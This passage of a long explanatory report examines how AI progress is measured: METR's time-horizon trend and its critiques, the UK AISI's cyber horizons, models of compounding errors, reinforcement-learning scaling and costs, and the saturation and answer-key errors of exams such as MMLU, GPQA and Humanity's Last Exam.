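*How to game the METR plot*, a widely read critique published by shash42 in December 2025, pointed out that the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests, and these failures lowered the whole curve. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had limited its models' cybersecurity training for safety reasons.

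Running a model several times on the same task adds less information than it would if the attempts were independent, as METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Eight runs on each of 14 tasks therefore give far less information than one run on each of 112 different tasks.

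METR's researchers accept that there are too few tasks and attribute this to cost. A co-author of the study, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The shortage of tasks near a model's horizon also affects the trend less than it affects that model's own figure, because the trend uses several models and tasks of very different lengths.

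shash42 had a second suspicion, that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee answered in the comments by fitting a different curve, which also gave exponential growth. The employee's explanation was that the suite's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and that models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. shash42 then became more inclined to think that the choice of curve didn't matter.

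The complaint about public task topics is harder to answer. METR published a short description of each HCAST task, so a company could train a model on similar problems and lengthen its time horizon, even without meaning to. Many of the tasks in the decisive range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which companies want their models to do well anyway. Kwa largely concedes the point, saying that any task a computer can mark can also be used for training, and that METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Excluding the public tasks can help detect memorised answers, but not the effect of training on similar problems.

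In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin argued that the benchmark supports no meaningful conclusions. He counted about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Because only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, he thinks most had a financial reason to work slowly. METR's review of 50 recordings found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

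He repeatedly heard in reply to an earlier version of the essay that such errors affect all tasks equally. He disagreed, arguing that specialists would save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which can't get much shorter. If METR had timed more specialists, the range of task lengths would have been narrower and the estimated doubling time longer. This could well be right, but other errors work in the opposite direction. Time spent reading instructions inflates short tasks proportionally more than long ones, which makes growth look slower than it was. Growth would also look slower if more skilled people took the harder tasks. The net effect is unknown.

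Witkin also noted that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, which he expected to be enormous. ErnestScribbler later included this uncertainty and got intervals 14% wider, which suggests that random error in the human times is modest. This result can't rule out a bias shared by everyone METR recruited.

The tasks are tidier than most work. METR rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake is costly or whether the situation changes while the agent is working. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take at least a minute, and Witkin argued that METR should have made this its main result. This result is a good reason not to equate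 a two-hour horizon with two hours of office work, but it measures performance in early 2025 and is weak evidence of how fast performance on messy tasks has improved since.

### Horizons for other kinds of task

Different tasks, timed on different people, are a better test of the trend than another analysis of METR's data. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared the software trend with existing benchmarks in other fields and with data on Tesla's self-driving software. Only overall scores were published for most of the benchmarks, so METR often had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, then calculate the horizon that would produce each score.

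| Kind of task | 50% horizon, best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

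Time horizons differ enormously between fields, but their growth rates differ much less, except in self-driving. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Computer use was difficult partly because models struggled to control the mouse. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks.

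A time horizon makes no sense for tasks that don't get much harder as they get longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is of little use in judging what the model can do. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, and METR could not explain why. Matthias Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that, across a broad range of labour-market tasks, the time a task takes people only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite this result as a warning about extending the method beyond software.

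Even where task length predicts difficulty, the time horizon depends on whose completion times are used as the human baseline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. It found the horizons useful for ranking models but specific to the benchmark and the human baseline chosen.

Witkin was not persuaded by the comparison across fields. In a reply to a reader published by Transformer, he argued that the other benchmarks have the same faults as METR's, that annotators had guessed how long many of the tasks take people, and that AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks. METR's description of its data partly supports his criticism. For one set of maths contest problems, Kwa estimated the times from the length of the exam and his own experience of taking it. METR also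 warned that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect rapid progress. Self-driving was the only case that did not come from a benchmark, and it improved the slowest, but one case can't show that the benchmarks caused the difference.

### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI used experts' estimates of how long the tasks take and gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it described as an upper bound.

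By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported. This is for 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Some of the fall reflects a change of period, since the new trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and the old one in early 2023. METR's doubling time also shortens when the trend starts later.

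AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model changed the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When AISI calculated the 80% trend from METR's software results since late 2024, it got 4.2 months. METR's tasks and human times were different from AISI's, so this agreement is stronger evidence than another analysis of METR's data would be. Still, both suites consist of checkable technical problems, which AI companies have strong reasons to train for.

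The token limit keeps the models comparable, but it probably understates the growth. In AISI's larger simulations of attacks on company networks, recent models gained disproportionately from higher token limits and were probably still improving at 100 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates on the smaller tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them.

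## Why task length might grow exponentially

METR and AISI have found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every few months, while scores on many short tests rise by a point or two at a time. The same models can show both trends, because a small cut in the error rate at each step makes much longer tasks feasible.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 50% gives the horizon in steps:

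n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

With an error rate of 1%, the horizon is 69 steps. With 0.5%, it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if errors halve every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. Over the same period, a test of single steps would show accuracy rising from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, with each gain smaller than the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

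The formula doesn't explain why errors should fall by a steady proportion, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. Error rates typically fall as a power law in the computation used for training, so each halving requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Because companies have increased computation exponentially, errors should halve at regular intervals.

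This predicts the shape of the curve correctly, but not its speed. Under a standard rule for pre-training, halving the error takes about 90 times as much computation. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that training computation grows about 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms and data contribute a further 2.8-fold, or roughly 11-fold together. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes about 22 months, three times as long as METR's long-run doubling time. Either the mistakes that matter in METR's tasks have become rarer much faster than the rule implies, or agents have improved in some other way, perhaps by noticing and fixing their mistakes.

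### Ord's half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided counting them by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

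Under this model, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. Halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, which would explain why METR found the 50% and 80% horizons growing at almost the same pace. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

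GPT-5's ratio is further off, at about 0.18 (25 minutes to 137). With a half-life of 137 minutes, Ord's model predicts 88% success on 25-minute tasks and 9% on eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve gives 80% and 26%. If METR's curve is right, GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less often on long ones. This comparison doesn't settle which curve is right, because METR's 80% horizon is itself taken from a fitted curve, and Ord found that his curve and METR's fitted the earlier models about equally well.

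One possible reason for the misfit is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Perhaps many runs go wrong early because the agent misreads an instruction, and those that survive are on the right track. This would reproduce GPT-5's ratio only if the risk per minute fell by about a fifth with each doubling of the time spent on the task.

Another possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord pointed out. Even if each task had its own constant failure rate, the average success rate over easy and hard tasks would decline more slowly than his model predicts, because models would still complete many of the easy ones at long lengths. There is good evidence that difficulty varies in this way. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. According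 to METR, all its attempts had the same result on about two thirds of such tasks. The risk of failure could also be falling as a task goes on, and success rates alone can't separate the two effects.

Both explanations are compatible with exponential growth. If the failure rate halves on easy and hard tasks alike, the curve keeps its shape and shifts to tasks twice as long. The misfit matters more for anyone who needs reliability, because the half-life model gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of two minutes, about four times what METR's curve gives.

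People's success rates decline even more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. From this, the half-life model predicts a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. The slower decline could also result from averaging over people of different ability.

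### Counting steps directly

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families on a long task that required little planning or knowledge. They gave the models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

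All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would complete 69 turns about half the time. Larger models went longer without a mistake. They already had all the knowledge the task needed, so greater size must have made them more reliable in some way other than by adding knowledge.

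The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. The researchers think this happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

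Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. So the assumption of a constant error rate, which overestimated the older kind of model, may be more accurate for reasoning models. This difference alone could have lengthened horizons once reasoning models arrived.

In a final experiment, the researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to an accuracy of 99.81% per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for the 18-fold difference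 in length between them.

These step counts don't carry over to METR's tasks, where GPT-5's horizon was only about a quarter longer than Grok 4's. Adding numbers has only one correct method, and the researchers gave no credit for catching a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success at this addition task necessary for long real-world tasks but far from sufficient.

### The same progress on two scales

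A horizon has no upper limit, unlike a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the difference between the best model and a cheap one shrinks for the first engineer but grows for the second.

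Fogelson and colleagues also used METR's seven-month trend to compare the frontier with models trained on a fixed budget. Those models improve only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so they move along the same trend at about 55% of the frontier's speed. The table is calculated from their constants, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. They call the results stylised estimates, not forecasts.

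| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier: 50% horizon | Frontier: success on one-hour tasks | Fixed budget: 50% horizon | Fixed budget: success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 12% | 6 minutes | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 89% | 80 minutes | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 99.8% | 18 hours | 92% |

The frontier's success rate on one-hour tasks rises by 77 points in the first four years and 11 in the next four, while its horizon grows by a factor of about 116 in each period. The gap between frontier and cheap models shrinks from 33 points to about 7 in success rate, but grows from about ten hours to well over a thousand in horizon. A finding that cheap models are catching up may therefore reflect only the choice of measure.

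### Why the pace picked up

None of this explains why the doubling time got shorter after 2023. From 2020 to 2023, companies mainly scaled up pre-training, with "a tiny bit of other training on top", according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics.

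The effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per task are hard to separate, because the training makes long reasoning useful, and long reasoning uses more computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate how much each contributed, using OpenAI's published charts. In one early comparison, reinforcement learning notably improved performance at the same length of reasoning, but reasoning about 30 times as long improved it much more. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation when the model was used, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

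### A temporary boost?

Companies could accept such a poor return on computation only because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between OpenAI's o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training by less than a tenth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. In October 2025, Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that its rivals were close. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the end of "cheap RL-scaling".

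*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and forecast a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to use a sizable share of computation. The faster period would still have a lasting effect, since two years at that pace leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slower one. A reader added that growth in 80% horizons seemed to have slowed already, rising steeply up to o3 and then returning to its earlier slope. But 80% horizons depend heavily on the curve METR fits, so this was weak evidence.

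METR's measurements in 2026 don't show the predicted slowdown. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with seven months well outside the confidence interval. Cotra estimated that the old trend implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. A slowdown among the latest few models might still not show up in a trend fitted over many, and the forecast period has another year left.

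Ord's argument about costs may be right even if the forecast is wrong. He claimed that further gains from reinforcement learning would be expensive, and companies may have paid for them. They may also have found more efficient training methods or used their own models to help with research.

Reinforcement learning did not produce a sudden leap when companies first scaled it up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours that month. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, which looks more like faster growth than a one-off jump.

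### Whether longer horizons cost more to run

If longer horizons came mainly from spending more on each task, METR's trend would exaggerate what is practical. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined this using a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. He divided the limit by the horizon to get the model's cost per hour of work, measured by the time a human would need.

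At their cheapest points, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near their longest horizons, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 $120 and o3 $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, possibly several times too high.

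His method has a more basic problem. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the spending limit has to be high enough for a four-hour task even if the horizon is two hours. Dividing that limit by two hours overstates what a two-hour task costs.

The token counts in METR's public data allow a more direct estimate of costs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29. Across successive frontier models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would be paid for the same task, and that share has not trended upward. Even if runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price are counted as failures, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024.

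These figures probably understate what the models cost, because successful runs tend to be cheaper. Including failures raises the costs, particularly for o1 and o3, but still doesn't produce an upward trend. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a task at the 50% horizon costs about 6% of a person's pay per success, plus the cost of someone's time to check which attempts worked.

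## Scores on general knowledge exams

Time horizons date only from 2025, and most earlier claims about the pace of AI rested on exams, which are long lists of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. A model usually answers each question in one go, so errors don't build up over many steps as they can in METR's tasks. Three broad exams have been the standard in turn, each harder than the one before.

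### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020. Students had collected its roughly 16,000 questions from practice exams and textbooks in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and school mathematics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored about 35%, and Hendrycks's team estimated that specialists would get about 90% in their own subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. According to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the history of such tests, frontier models had passed 90% by 2024 and MMLU was no longer useful for distinguishing them.

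GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) followed in November 2023. David Rein, now at METR, led the project. His team hired people who had or were pursuing doctorates to write biology, physics and chemistry questions that a web search wouldn't answer. Each question again has four options. Codesota reports that specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%.

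Most evaluators use a subset of GPQA called Diamond. *GPQA Diamond*, by the model-testing company Vals AI, explains that it contains 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. People with doctorates averaged about 70% when OpenAI gave them these questions. Vals AI ran 138 models on Diamond. GPT-3.5 got 31%, barely above guessing. OpenAI's o1 passed 70% in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% in November 2025, two years after the exam came out. The record is 95.5%, set by Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. Vals AI has since stopped giving the test to new models.

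By then evaluators had a harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), introduced in January 2025. Hendrycks also led this project, at the Center for AI Safety, with the company Scale AI. McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* that Hendrycks got the idea after Elon Musk dismissed MMLU as undergraduate-level. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries submitted questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The final exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Only about a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so guessing earns at most about 5%.

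Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came without a human score because nobody knows enough to take all of it. Hendrycks suggested that models would match experts once they scored above 50%. Models pass that mark sooner with tools such as web search. The scores below come from McKenna's report, the score collections Wizwand (*Reasoning & General on HLE*) and AI Stats, and the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Humanity's Last Exam*).

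| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% | – |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | – | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 53.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 55.5% | 64.5% |

In February 2025, Frank Downing, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, told clients that models could saturate the exam within 12 months. A year later, Opus 4.6 scored just over 50%, even with tools.

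### Why scores follow an S-curve

Most exams have a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve and a model's ability rises by one standard deviation every year. Suppose also that the model correctly answers every question below its ability and guesses among four options on the rest.

| Year | Questions the model can answer | Score, with guesses | Points gained |
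|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27% | – |
| 2 | 16% | 37% | 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 26 |
| 4 | 84% | 88% | 26 |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 10 |

Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the yearly gain goes from 10 points to 26 and back to 10 because most of the questions are of medium difficulty. An analyst with only the first three scores would conclude that progress had more than doubled in speed, and one with only the last three would report a slump. To recognise a real acceleration in the steep part of the curve, an analyst would need to know how difficulty is distributed across the questions, which exam-makers rarely know in advance.

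Vals AI's results allow a rough check using real data. The four models below came out about seven months apart, and each was at or near the top of the list at the time. The last column shows the growth in the odds that a model knows an answer, after correcting for lucky guesses by subtracting 25 from the score and dividing by 75.

| Model | Released | Score on GPQA Diamond | Points gained | Odds multiplied by |
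|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 23 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% | 15 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 7 | 2.9 |

The pace of progress fell by two-thirds when measured in points but hardly changed when measured in odds. Neither measure shows acceleration, although time horizons were growing faster in these years than before. The last odds figure is sensitive to small errors in the answer key because Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about nine questions. If the key were wrong on three of them, and Grok 4 had lost marks on the same three, the odds would have risen by a factor of 3.8 instead of 2.9.

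No later model in Vals AI's list scored above 95.5% on GPQA. Over the same months, the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 156 in February 2026 to 162 in June. Models were still getting better, but GPQA had too few hard questions left to measure the improvement.

### Wrong answers in the key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of all questions in the exam had errors. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors.

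Humanity's Last Exam has a worse problem because it accepted only questions that the leading models of 2024 had failed. A sound question passes this filter only if it is hard, but a question with a wrong official answer almost always passes, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 submissions have wrong official answers and that models can solve 90% of the other 980. The filter then keeps 98 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 2% of the submissions to 17% of the exam.

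Human reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but the organisers didn't require them to check an answer fully if it would take more than five minutes. The organisers also paid outsiders to report errors and removed every correctly flagged question from the final version of April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Many errors remained. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The organisers did their own review and arrived at about 18% for these fields and 15% overall.

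If 15% of the answers are wrong, a perfect candidate would score around 85%, and Mythos Preview's 64.7% is already three quarters of that. Wrong answers also make it hard to compare two strong models, because the better one may lose marks for correct answers. The September 2026 update on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, meant for when models reach this "noise ceiling". Artificial Analysis no longer includes the original in its main index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original among legacy tests, next to GPQA Diamond, and uses a selection of 1,000 questions instead.

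The filter also makes early progress look faster than it was. A model that gets a question right half the time may fail it by chance during filtering, and the question then goes into the exam. If the same models had retaken the exam, their scores would have gone up a little without any progress. This probably explains some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam, but the later climb past 50% is far too large to be due to luck.

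### Tools, settings and leaked questions

McKenna called the 26.6% scored by OpenAI's deep research a nearly threefold jump over o1, but deep research could search the web and o1 could not. Wizwand lists several models both with and without tools, and those models score 15 to 20 points higher with them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 31.5% without tools and 51.8% with them. A chart that begins with models working without tools and ends with models using them therefore shows a rise that comes partly from the change in test conditions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that leaderboards also mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part, and that leading chatbots all give the wrong answer when asked for the current record.

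Other settings affect scores nearly as much. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. In the series of published results in Keenable's *Claude's highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*, the biggest step is the next one, from 65% to 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The two Claude 4 models that followed in May look worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic got the 84.8% by sampling many answers to each question and selecting among them. Vals AI measured 75.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of 16 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 20 in Anthropic's results.

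ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gap on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. This difference of 37.2 percentage points is larger than the gain most new releases make on any exam.

Contamination is harder to measure, since companies rarely disclose their training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for it by writing new questions to match a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but most frontier models did about equally well on both. Models with web search can also look up answers they haven't memorised. A later Scale AI study of search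 agents found that, on about 3% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a third benchmark, the agents came across a copy of the benchmark with its answers. These faults are far too small to account for GPQA's rise from 31% to 95%.

### An exam that is new every year

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, largely avoids leaks because its organisers choose six new problems each July. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of them and scored 28 out of 42, silver-medal level. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and one solution took the systems three days. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text within the students' time limit. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks, AFP reported in *AI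 catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, according to NDTV.

Models have solved one more problem each year, but the problems vary in difficulty, so equal steps in the count don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. The count also leaves out what may have been the biggest advance, in 2025, when models went from spending days on translated problems to spending a few hours on the original text. The contest results are good evidence that memorised answers don't explain AI's progress in mathematics. They are a coarse measure of its speed, because the number of whole problems solved can only range from zero to six, and models have now reached six.

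### Learning a board game

Most of these exams test what a model can already do. In 2026 Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models learn from experience, and at first they did not. A model plays the opening part of the board game Earthborne Rangers many times and can take notes. The game is obscure enough that the model has probably not memorised it. The score is the number of objectives the model reaches, out of 21. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

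Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. All of them scored far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player had reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. The models managed fatigue poorly. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

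That result is already out of date. According to an October update summarised on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI now bans the card in order to measure general skill at the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models since Astra have on average scored above the median human, and have occasionally matched the best human.

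A high score alone doesn't prove learning, so Epoch AI also compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. In July, the extra practice made no difference or even lowered scores. By October, it added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting, and two to three to the scores of other frontier models. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

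The change may be less abrupt than it looks. Epoch AI revised its rules several times between July and September, for instance to count the better of the last two playthroughs instead of an average. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark at Epoch AI's request, thought that the note-taking set-up was holding models back. The human comparison is also small, since only 13 people completed the experiment. Still, anyone who concluded from July's flat scores that this ability was years away would have been wrong within months.

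### Timing one exam against the next

Models took a little over three years to reach 90% on MMLU and two years on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis retired Humanity's Last Exam within 21 months. These times do not show that progress is speeding up, because they cover different ranges of scores. When MMLU appeared, GPT-3 could already answer about a quarter of it, after allowing for guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 began at 9%, and no model has yet come close to completing the exam.

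It is fairer to compare how long models took to cover a similar range of scores on each exam. Corrected again for lucky guesses, MMLU scores rose from 25% to 82% in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPQA Diamond scores rose from 34% to 84% in 14 months, about twice as fast. There was no similar speed-up between GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA scores rose from 7% with GPT-3.5 to 64% with o1 in 21 months, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, rose from 9% to 56% in 18 months. These results are consistent with a faster pace after GPT-4, but not with a further speed-up since. Even the difference between MMLU and GPQA could come from the exams themselves. GPQA covers three sciences at one level, so its questions are probably closer together in difficulty than MMLU's, and a model improving at the same rate would move through that range of scores sooner.

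Exams are better for isolating the effect of one change. Vals AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 198 questions with and without written reasoning. The model scored 75.3% with reasoning and 67.4% without it, a gap that neither an S-curve nor a difference between exams can explain.

Evaluators can also learn more from easy questions by testing whether models answer them consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. A model with a near-perfect score on single tries may thus still have plenty of room to become more reliable, and a chart of average scores would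 hardly show that improvement.

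## Combined indices and statistical tests for acceleration

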